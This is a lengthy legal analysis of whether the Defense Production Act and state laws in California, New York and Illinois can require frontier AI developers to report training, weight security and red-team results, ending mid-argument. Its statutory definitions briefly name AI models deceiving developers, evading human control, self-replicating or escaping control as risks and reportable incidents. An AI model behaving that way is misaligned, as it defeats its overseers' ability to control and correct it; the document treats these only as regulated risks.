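# The Defense Production Act and State Law as Legal Bases for Frontier AI Reporting

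## What the 2023 order and the state laws required

Frontier AI reporting laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to disclose what they are training, how they protect it, what dangers their tests have found and what has gone wrong. In the United States, the federal government acted first, through an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct and support private industry for national defense. California instead wrote reporting duties into state law. Its legislature passed one bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and a narrower one in 2025, which he signed. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

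These duties apply to a small group of companies. A modern AI model is a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called model weights, that are adjusted during training. Training the largest models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and lawmakers have used that amount to decide who must report. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. A company can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet be sure what the model will be able to do.

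### Where each kind of law gets its force

An executive order is a written directive that the president issues without a vote of Congress. It can impose duties on private companies only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Presidents can instruct federal agencies because the Constitution puts them at the head of the executive branch, but in practice, ordering a company to hand over its test results requires a statute.

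*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens by invoking the general authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America", a standard phrase. Section 4.2, which contains the reporting requirements, cites the Defense Production Act by name.

Three of the Act's seven titles still matter. Title I lets the government put its own orders first, allocate goods and compel companies to accept contracts. Title III lets it use loans, loan guarantees and purchases to build up industries that defense needs. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* describes how President Donald Trump used Title III in April 2026 to support coal, oil, gas and power-grid projects. Title VII contains the general provisions, including one that allows voluntary agreements between the government and private firms. CBS News' *Trump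 invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* covers the use of that provision for munitions in June 2026. Title VII also includes section 705, which lets the government gather information. The 2023 reporting demands were based on section 705, although section 4.2 of the 2023 order cited only the Act as a whole.

The dispute over the Act's scope is older than its use for AI. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime measure into a general tool of economic policy by broadening the definition of national defense.

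Unlike a president, a state legislature does not need to find a grant of power before it acts. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, which have a general authority, known as the police power, to legislate for health, safety and welfare. California's legislature could therefore pass a safety law without federal permission. State laws are still subject to federal limits, including preemption, under which a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it or that covers a subject Congress has reserved for itself. California's drafters acknowledged this limit in both of their bills with a clause that withdraws the law to the extent that federal law preempts it.

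### Section 4.2 of the 2023 order

In section 4.2, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties on developers of certain models and owners of very large computing clusters by January 28, 2024, 90 days after the order.

The developers were companies building, or showing an intent to build, "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. Under the order, it counted as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (essentially, weights) and performed at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.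 A model with such abilities counted even if safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

A company cannot easily apply that definition to a model it has yet to train. The order therefore set interim numerical thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, issued its own. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in one data center connected by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second.

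A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer because they reach only part of that speed. At its theoretical maximum, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes, which suggests how much more cautious the drafters were about biology.

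Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above the reporting threshold had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Developers owed more, and owed it on a continuing basis. They had to report on three subjects:

- **Training and its security.** Companies had to describe any current or planned work to train, develop or produce a dual-use foundation model, along with the physical and digital protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with it.
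- **Possession of the weights.** They had to state who owned and who held the model weights, and how they protected them. A thief who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model.
- **Results of adversarial safety tests.** In red-teaming, as the field calls it, testers attack a system to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Companies had to report how their models did in such tests and what they had done in response.

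The order required companies to base their red-teaming reports on testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had 270 days to write it. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on four risks: lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

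Section 4.2 only required companies to report information to the federal government. It did not require them to run tests or publish anything, and it did not give the Commerce Department the power to stop a training run or block a release.

The same section covered foreign customers who rent American cloud computing to train large models. Biden based these provisions on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and told the Commerce Department to propose regulations. The argument over the Defense Production Act does not apply to those provisions.

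### California's two bills

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, passed both chambers of the legislature at the end of August 2024. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, noted at the time that the bill drew on concepts from the 2023 order. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same speeds for a computing cluster, but also required that the training cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill also covered developers who further trained an existing covered model using more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

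SB 1047 went well beyond reporting. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make a full shutdown possible, and write a safety and security protocol. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, send that copy to the state attorney general, and give the attorney general access to the full version on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably severe harm. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable.

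Each year a developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, with the first due within 30 days of a model's release. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The theft or escape of model weights would have counted as an incident, even if no one was hurt, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Cluster operators would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

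Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) cites the governor's concerns about which models the bill covered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics had raised a related objection. They argued that a fixed threshold that officials could not extend to other measures would become outdated, covering routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the veto message called for a more empirical approach and led to an expert working group, whose report shaped the next attempt at legislation.

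That attempt was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). The statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and carries most of the duties.

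A large developer's central duty is to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company defines its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased weights and handles risks from models it uses only in-house. The company must comply with the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

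California thus lets each company set its own safety standard and makes the company's commitments binding. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. However, a weak framework may satisfy the law if it covers the ten topics and the company follows it.

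Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report must give the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include this information in a model card or system card, the technical description that many companies already release with a model.

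The statute requires two kinds of report to the state and exempts both from California's public records law. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

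The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if the result is death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it. Only this last category could plausibly give the office early warning, because the others require that harm has already occurred.

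SB 53 requires more disclosure to the public than section 4.2 of the order did, but less to the government. The order had no equivalent of California's publication duties. However, section 4.2 required reports to the Commerce Department on planned training runs, who holds a model's weights, and the locations of large clusters. SB 53 does not require developers to report any of these to California. It also omits much of SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the shutdown capability, the pre-training duties, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline and penalties tied to computing cost among the provisions that legislators dropped.

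### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The first version was more like SB 1047. It applied to developers who had spent over $100 million on computing and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but only after she and legislators agreed on changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the text with one close to California's law.

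The result, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions of frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The framework, the transparency reports and the quarterly summaries all carry over. New York's additions mostly concern the regulator:

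- Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.
- A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from the point at which it determines that one has occurred or has facts enough for a reasonable belief. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement gives names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and the developer must renew it at least every two years.
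- The office can write rules and may consider new reporting requirements. In California the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the definitions.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI. The audit requirement revives part of SB 1047. According to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general.

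Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, an auditor sees unredacted material and judges whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on its framework, published reports and filings. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The engrossed version also requires a disclosure statement like New York's, renewed every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections take effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements on January 1, 2028.

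All three state laws let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted and the state designates it. New York still requires copies of the federal reports, and under the engrossed Illinois text the federal rule must also require independent audits.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Filed with government | Published | Deadline for incidents |
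|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, section 4.2 | Developers above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data); owners of clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Commerce Department: training and security, possession of weights, red-team results; cluster location and size | Nothing | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Attorney general: redacted protocol and audit report, annual compliance statement | Redacted protocol and audit report | 72 hours |
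| SB 53 | Frontier developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services: quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | Framework, transparency reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| RAISE Act | As SB 53 | Department of Financial Services: quarterly summaries, disclosure statement every two years | Framework, transparency reports | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
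| SB 315 | As SB 53 | Emergency management agency: quarterly summaries, annual disclosure statement, redacted audit report | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted report | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |

### Chronology, October 2023 to December 2026

- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **August 29, 2024:** SB 1047 completes its passage through the California legislature.
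- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes it.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes the 2023 order.
- **July 2025:** A proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws fails in Congress.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws. Hochul signs the RAISE Act on December 19 in spite of it; IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the order's weapons as Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.
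- **January 1, 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **March 27, 2026:** Hochul signs the rewritten RAISE Act.
- **July 6, 2026:** Pritzker signs SB 315.
- **December 2026:** SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

Trump revoked the federal reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, and no new duty under the Act has replaced it. The White House is also hostile to the state laws. The comparison between the Act and a state's police power depends on which was more likely to survive in court and which gave a government better means of making an unwilling company comply.

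## The case that the Defense Production Act authorized the demands

Supporters of the 2023 order could argue that Congress made the president responsible for ensuring that American industry can supply what national defense needs, and gave him power to collect the information this requires. Because military suppliers already build AI into aircraft, sensors and security software, the government may ask the few companies that make the most capable models what they are building, whether it works and how they guard it. On this view, section 4.2 only required companies in a new industry to answer familiar kinds of questions.

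Whether the argument succeeds depends first on the wording of section 705, and then on how much the Act counts as national defense.

### The wording of section 705

The main power is in the first sentence of the section, which the U.S. Code titles *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It entitles the president to obtain information from "any person", require that person to keep records and file reports, inspect their books, premises and property, and take their sworn testimony. He may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act and the rules and orders issued under it. The power lasts while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards.

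Almost every phrase in the provision helps the government. "Any person" includes a company that has never had a defense contract. "Or otherwise" leaves the method open, so the government can use a questionnaire or a quarterly email as well as a subpoena. Under "necessary or appropriate", the government has to show only that asking for the information makes sense, not that it cannot manage without it. "In his discretion" leaves that judgment to the president, which gives a court reason to defer to him.

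Section 705 covers only information that serves the enforcement or administration of the Act, so the government cannot use it to question companies about whatever worries it. A skeptic might say that there must first be something to administer, such as a priority order or a loan, and section 4.2 contained neither. Supporters can reply that administering the Act includes deciding whether to use it. Officials cannot sensibly decide to finance an industry under Title III, or to give military orders priority under Title I, without knowing who makes the product and how good it is.

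The strongest support for the demands is the section's second sentence, which Congress added in December 2003. Under it, the president's authority "includes" obtaining information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. Such a study normally comes before any decision to intervene, and the sentence does not require an intervention to follow. The word "includes" also implies that the power extends beyond these studies. The government can therefore defend the AI reports as an industry study or, if a court thinks they look too little like one, as still appropriate to administering the Act.

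Congress required the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only when no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. Section 4.2 seems to meet these conditions. The order listed what the Commerce Department was to ask, and no federal agency had a program for collecting data on training runs or model weights. *The AI Executive Order*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that many leading developers had agreed to disclose some safety information voluntarily, but an agreement to disclose information does not mean that an agency already has it.

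Much of the rest of section 705 protects those who must respond. A company may hand over certified copies and keep its original records in their usual place. Anyone under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish or disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks that rule faces the same maximum punishment as someone who willfully refuses to report: a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Supporters can fairly argue from these provisions that Congress expected the government to collect trade secrets under section 705 and planned for it.

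### National defense as the Act defines it

Section 705 serves the Act's purposes, which relate to national defense. Morrison Foerster cites the Congressional Research Service for the rule that any use of a major authority under the Act must promote or support national defense or otherwise be needed for it. The government's case therefore depends on a broad definition of national defense, which the Act provides.

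The first sentence of the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" covers programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The second adds "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" and emergency preparedness activities under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law. The Stafford Act defines those activities as measures to prepare for or reduce a hazard's effects on civilians, deal with the immediate emergency, and repair vital utilities.

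A government lawyer could tie the order's reports to several of these. Test results showing that a company's model can find and exploit software flaws bear on the protection of power grids and water systems, and results on biological weapons bear on homeland security. The tie to emergency preparedness is weaker, because the Defense Production Act covers only preparedness activities conducted under the Stafford Act, which Biden did not invoke in section 4.2.

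Congress also declared in the Act that the international competitiveness of American industry directly affects its ability to support national defense. That finding lets the government treat competition with foreign AI developers as a defense matter even when no weapon is involved. Congress has also renewed the statute 53 times, by Morrison Foerster's count. Grabow sees the widening idea of national defense as an abuse, but a government lawyer could argue that Congress knew how presidents were reading the Act and renewed it anyway.

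### The survey program behind the order

Biden could use an existing channel for these reports. In 2012, President Barack Obama had delegated the Act's information-gathering power to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13603. The department passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. The bureau collects information under Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, titled "Industrial Base Surveys—Data Collections".

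An industrial base survey is a questionnaire that companies must answer. The Defense Department, the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies request these surveys to learn the state of an industry they depend on, according to the bureau's description in the Federal Register (2024). Most surveys ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production, research spending, investment and competitive outlook, and some add a few questions specific to the industry or the requesting agency. The bureau uses the answers to compare companies' performance and to warn of shrinking manufacturing capacity.

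In January 2010 the bureau published an assessment of counterfeit electronics in the defense supply chain, based on a survey that asked chip makers, distributors and contractors about the fake parts they had come across and how they tested for them. In January 2024 it began surveying how American companies obtained older generations of computer chips, out of concern about reliance on Chinese suppliers. The counterfeits survey is the more useful precedent for AI because it covered whether products were safe to rely on and how companies checked them, as well as how many the industry could make.

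The bureau treated the AI reports as another survey in this program and planned to collect them under the control number that the White House budget office had already issued for its industrial base assessments. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring an information request that lacks a valid control number.

This long practice shows that mandatory questionnaires under section 705 are routine and that companies other than defense contractors can receive them. It does not show that a court has approved them, much less that a court would approve a permanent reporting duty instead of a one-time study.

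### The proposed rule of September 2024

The government made its fullest argument on September 11, 2024, when the bureau proposed a rule to make the order's demands an ongoing obligation. The bureau had already sent AI companies a mandatory survey that January. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the industrial base regulations, but the department had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

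The bureau began its legal reasoning with things the military already buys. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI to improve handling and accuracy. Makers of satellites, cameras and radar use it to pick out signals from noise, and developers of security software use it to detect attacks sooner. Dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products further. Because governments and industries abroad are working to put such models into their own defense systems, the bureau argued, American defense suppliers must be able to do so too. From this it derived four needs for information:

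- The government must make sure that American models are available to defense suppliers, so it needs to know how many companies are building them or have the computers to do so. It could then decide whether to stimulate development or support particular kinds of model.
- A model that behaves unpredictably could cause accidents in military equipment, so the government needs to know how developers train and test their models for safety and reliability.
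- An enemy could disable or manipulate a model on which the military relies, so the government needs to know about developers' cybersecurity.
- Foreign adversaries or terrorists could use a model to develop weapons, so the government needs the results of red-team tests to judge whether to invest in countermeasures or safeguards.

The bureau tied each of these needs to a decision the government might have to make about the industrial base, in order to satisfy the words "enforcement or the administration" in section 705. This also gave a defense purpose to information that at first seems to be a safety regulator's concern. An air force that plans to put a model in a plane would want much the same test results as an agency responsible for public safety.

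The bureau's case was strongest for the first need, since counting producers and measuring their capacity is what an industrial base survey does. The fourth need is much further from the usual survey. It concerns what an enemy might do with a model that anyone can use, and the bureau connected it to the industrial base only by pointing to investments the government might then have to make. The bureau quoted only the first sentence of the Act's definition of national defense. It left out the sentence on critical infrastructure protection, which supports the fourth need more directly than anything it quoted.

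Under the proposed rule, a company would first have emailed a short notice, due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, disclosing any covered activity planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to revise an incomplete answer. If the bureau wanted something clarified, the company would have had seven days to respond and could have asked for more time.

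The questions had to address the order's three subjects, but the bureau added a fourth, covering other information about a model's safety and reliability and any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". A company that stopped its covered activities would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

The duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning any citizen or permanent resident, any individual located in the country, and any organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. The definition of a company included universities and research centers.

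The bureau kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model but changed some details. It counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, following industry convention, and included fine-tuning in its definition of training. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data. For computing clusters, it kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, measured without sparsity, a technique that raises chips' advertised speeds by skipping some calculations. But it raised the minimum network speed between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have left out some clusters that the order covered.

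Few companies would have had to report. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computing power than the model threshold. Morrison Foerster had pointed out a year earlier that training the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 318 times less computing than the threshold. The firm also expected some developers to avoid reporting by building models and clusters just under the limits, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below an export restriction.

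The bureau expected all the new respondents together to spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Shared among 15 companies, that is roughly 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time. The bureau promised to treat all submissions as confidential under section 705, and asked for advice on how to collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive".

These numbers help the government's case. A court asked whether the reports were "appropriate" would have seen that they required a modest amount of work from a few wealthy companies and were not published. The numbers help less on whether Congress meant section 705 to support continuing oversight of one technology, because the size of the burden does not determine the scope of the power. They do make it harder to argue that the reports had the vast economic significance that courts look for under the major questions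 doctrine.

### How far outside lawyers went

Lawyers who published commentary were more cautious than the bureau. Morrison Foerster's alert on the 2023 order described Biden's claim of authority, gave the Act's full definition of national defense, and ended with the question of whether the disclosures fell within it. The firm's lawyers evidently thought the claim serious enough to explain to clients, but they did not endorse it.

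In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the Act "already applies to AI" and cited section 4.2 as proof. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, republished the essay. Rozenshtein was writing about a different dispute, and he largely assumed the reporting demands were lawful without testing them against the wording of section 705.

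The essay also quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had earlier analyzed how the Act applies to AI. He says neither side's argument is "a slam dunk," but he is referring to the Pentagon's power to compel a sale under Title I, not to the reporting demands. The commentary offers stronger support for the claim that AI can fall within the Act than for Biden's particular reporting demands.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

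The dispute that prompted Rozenshtein's essay shows that a second administration, which had revoked Biden's order, also believed the Act applied to AI. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Officials also warned that Anthropic could lose its contract or might be labeled a supply-chain risk, according to Grantham-Philips of the Associated Press in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

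Rozenshtein judged that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains two different powers. The first lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, and the government uses it regularly, including for software. Applied to Anthropic, it would give the Pentagon faster access to the same service that everyone else buys. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. It has hardly used that power since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites.

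A company that receives a demand under section 705 has to answer questions, but its answers stay confidential and it can still choose what to build and whom to sell to. Under Title I, the government could tell the company what to supply and on what terms. Rozenshtein describes the threatened use of Title I as "orders of magnitude more coercive" than the reporting requirements, which Republicans had called overreach.

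The Pentagon may have wanted either of two things, and the law treats them differently. The first is Claude as it stood, without the contractual restrictions. The government could then argue that it was requesting an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product and that it sold no other version. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favored the government on this question. The second is a version of Claude retrained to remove its safeguards. That looks much more like a new product, and Baker argues that if Congress had meant to let presidents compel new products, it should have said so clearly in the Act. Commerce Department regulations also let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The government's best answer is that the Act's definition of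 services includes the development of critical technology.

Reports don't raise this difficulty. A developer that has run a red-team test already has the results, and section 705 expressly lets the president require reports. Supporters of the 2023 order can therefore argue that if Congress let the president direct what an AI company supplies, it would be strange if he could not first ask what the company has.

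Rozenshtein points out that the precedent also works in the other direction, since Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that AI falls entirely outside it. But neither precedent is a court decision, and there is an important difference between the cases. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for military work, which is close to the Act's original purpose, while the Commerce Department wanted test results for models that companies mostly sell to the public.

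In the end the administration used other powers. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later. Anthropic's lawsuits had mixed results, but they concerned the designations, so the courts did not have to decide how far Title I extends to AI.

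Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected that the threat went against the Act's purpose. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, they wrote that Congress passed the Act to mobilize industry for emergencies and national security, and accused the administration of using it for extortion. A defender of Biden's order could accept their description of the Act's purpose if dangerous AI capabilities count as a matter of national security.

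A threat can be effective even when its legal basis is doubtful. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that the mere availability of a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation. Pentagon leaders reportedly reasoned similarly in November 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia was without its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post account that officials discussed using the Act to press the board to reinstate him. The law offers no clear way to install an executive, but a Trump administration official said it could still serve as a warning, because the government could use it to force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. If the account is right, the officials' view of the Act was far broader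 than anything Biden's Commerce Department had proposed.

### The president's claim in September 2026

Trump also claimed broad authority over AI companies that September. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow improvements to their models, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of xAI and OpenAI, backed the idea. Two days later Trump dismissed the calls for regulation in a series of social media posts, writing, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* summarized this as an argument that the government already has enough authority to deal with AI's risks.

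The passages MeriTalk quotes do not name a statute, and it was unclear which rules Trump meant, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). The link to the Act comes from a Fox News report published four days after the posts, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), which attributed to Trump the view that the government can already rein in AI threats with the Act and existing national security laws. Experts warned in the same report that nobody had tested these tools against frontier models.

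A president's belief that he has a power is weak evidence that Congress gave it to him. Truman believed he could seize the steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not. The claim still helps the defenders of section 4.2, because it is hard for an administration to argue that the Act lets it stop a dangerous model but not ask whether a model is dangerous. But the claim goes well beyond what section 705 alone can support. Under that section, the president could learn of a threat from a developer's reports, but he would need other authority to stop the developer from training or releasing the model.

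## The case that the order stretched the Act

Eight days after Biden signed the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) noted that he was using a 73-year-old national security law to oversee a booming industry. By July 2024, Republican elected officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups had questioned whether this use of the Act was lawful, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The arguments concern the Act's purpose, the link between the reports and national defense, how clearly Congress must grant important powers, and the difference between studying an industry and monitoring it indefinitely.

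### Whether the Act reaches beyond supply

In early 2024 Sean Reyes, Utah's Republican attorney general, led 20 states in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, answering her department's request for comments on AI regulation. According to the Utah Attorney General, the states argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. They concluded that Biden had no authority to make the federal government a gatekeeper that imposes testing and reporting requirements on private companies.

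The complaint about gatekeeping does not fit section 4.2, which required no tests and gave the Commerce Department no power to hold back a model. The point about production is more serious, and Ashley Mehra developed it into a full legal argument in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University published shortly before Trump revoked the order.

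Mehra, then a law student at Yale, accepts that the wording of section 705 would by itself give a president wide discretion to demand reports from AI developers. But Congress limited these demands to information that serves the enforcement or administration of the Act, which she reads as a law about supply. In its declaration of policy, Congress told defense agencies to use the Act to keep productive capacity and supply adequate. Most past uses fit this purpose. Eisenhower expanded mineral production for the national stockpile, Reagan directed research into fiber optics and microelectronics for weapons, and Trump had General Motors make ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

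Mehra writes that AI "is not in short supply" and puts the AI market's revenue at more than $214 billion in the year after the order. Because the reports would not directly help the government produce or protect anything defense needed, she concludes that officials wanted them mainly to prepare future regulation.

The best reply is the sentence Congress added to section 705 in 2003, which covers studies of the industrial base's capabilities. Mehra quotes the sentence but gives it no separate weight. Congress did not require a shortage before such a study, and a government that had to wait for a shortage would learn of it too late to prevent it. The Act also does more than increase output. As Mehra notes, Congress gave the president power in 1988 to block foreign investments that threaten national security, and that power is in Title VII, as is section 705. This weakens one of the early critics'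 slogans, that the Act is about production and not restriction, and a duty to report restricts very little in any case.

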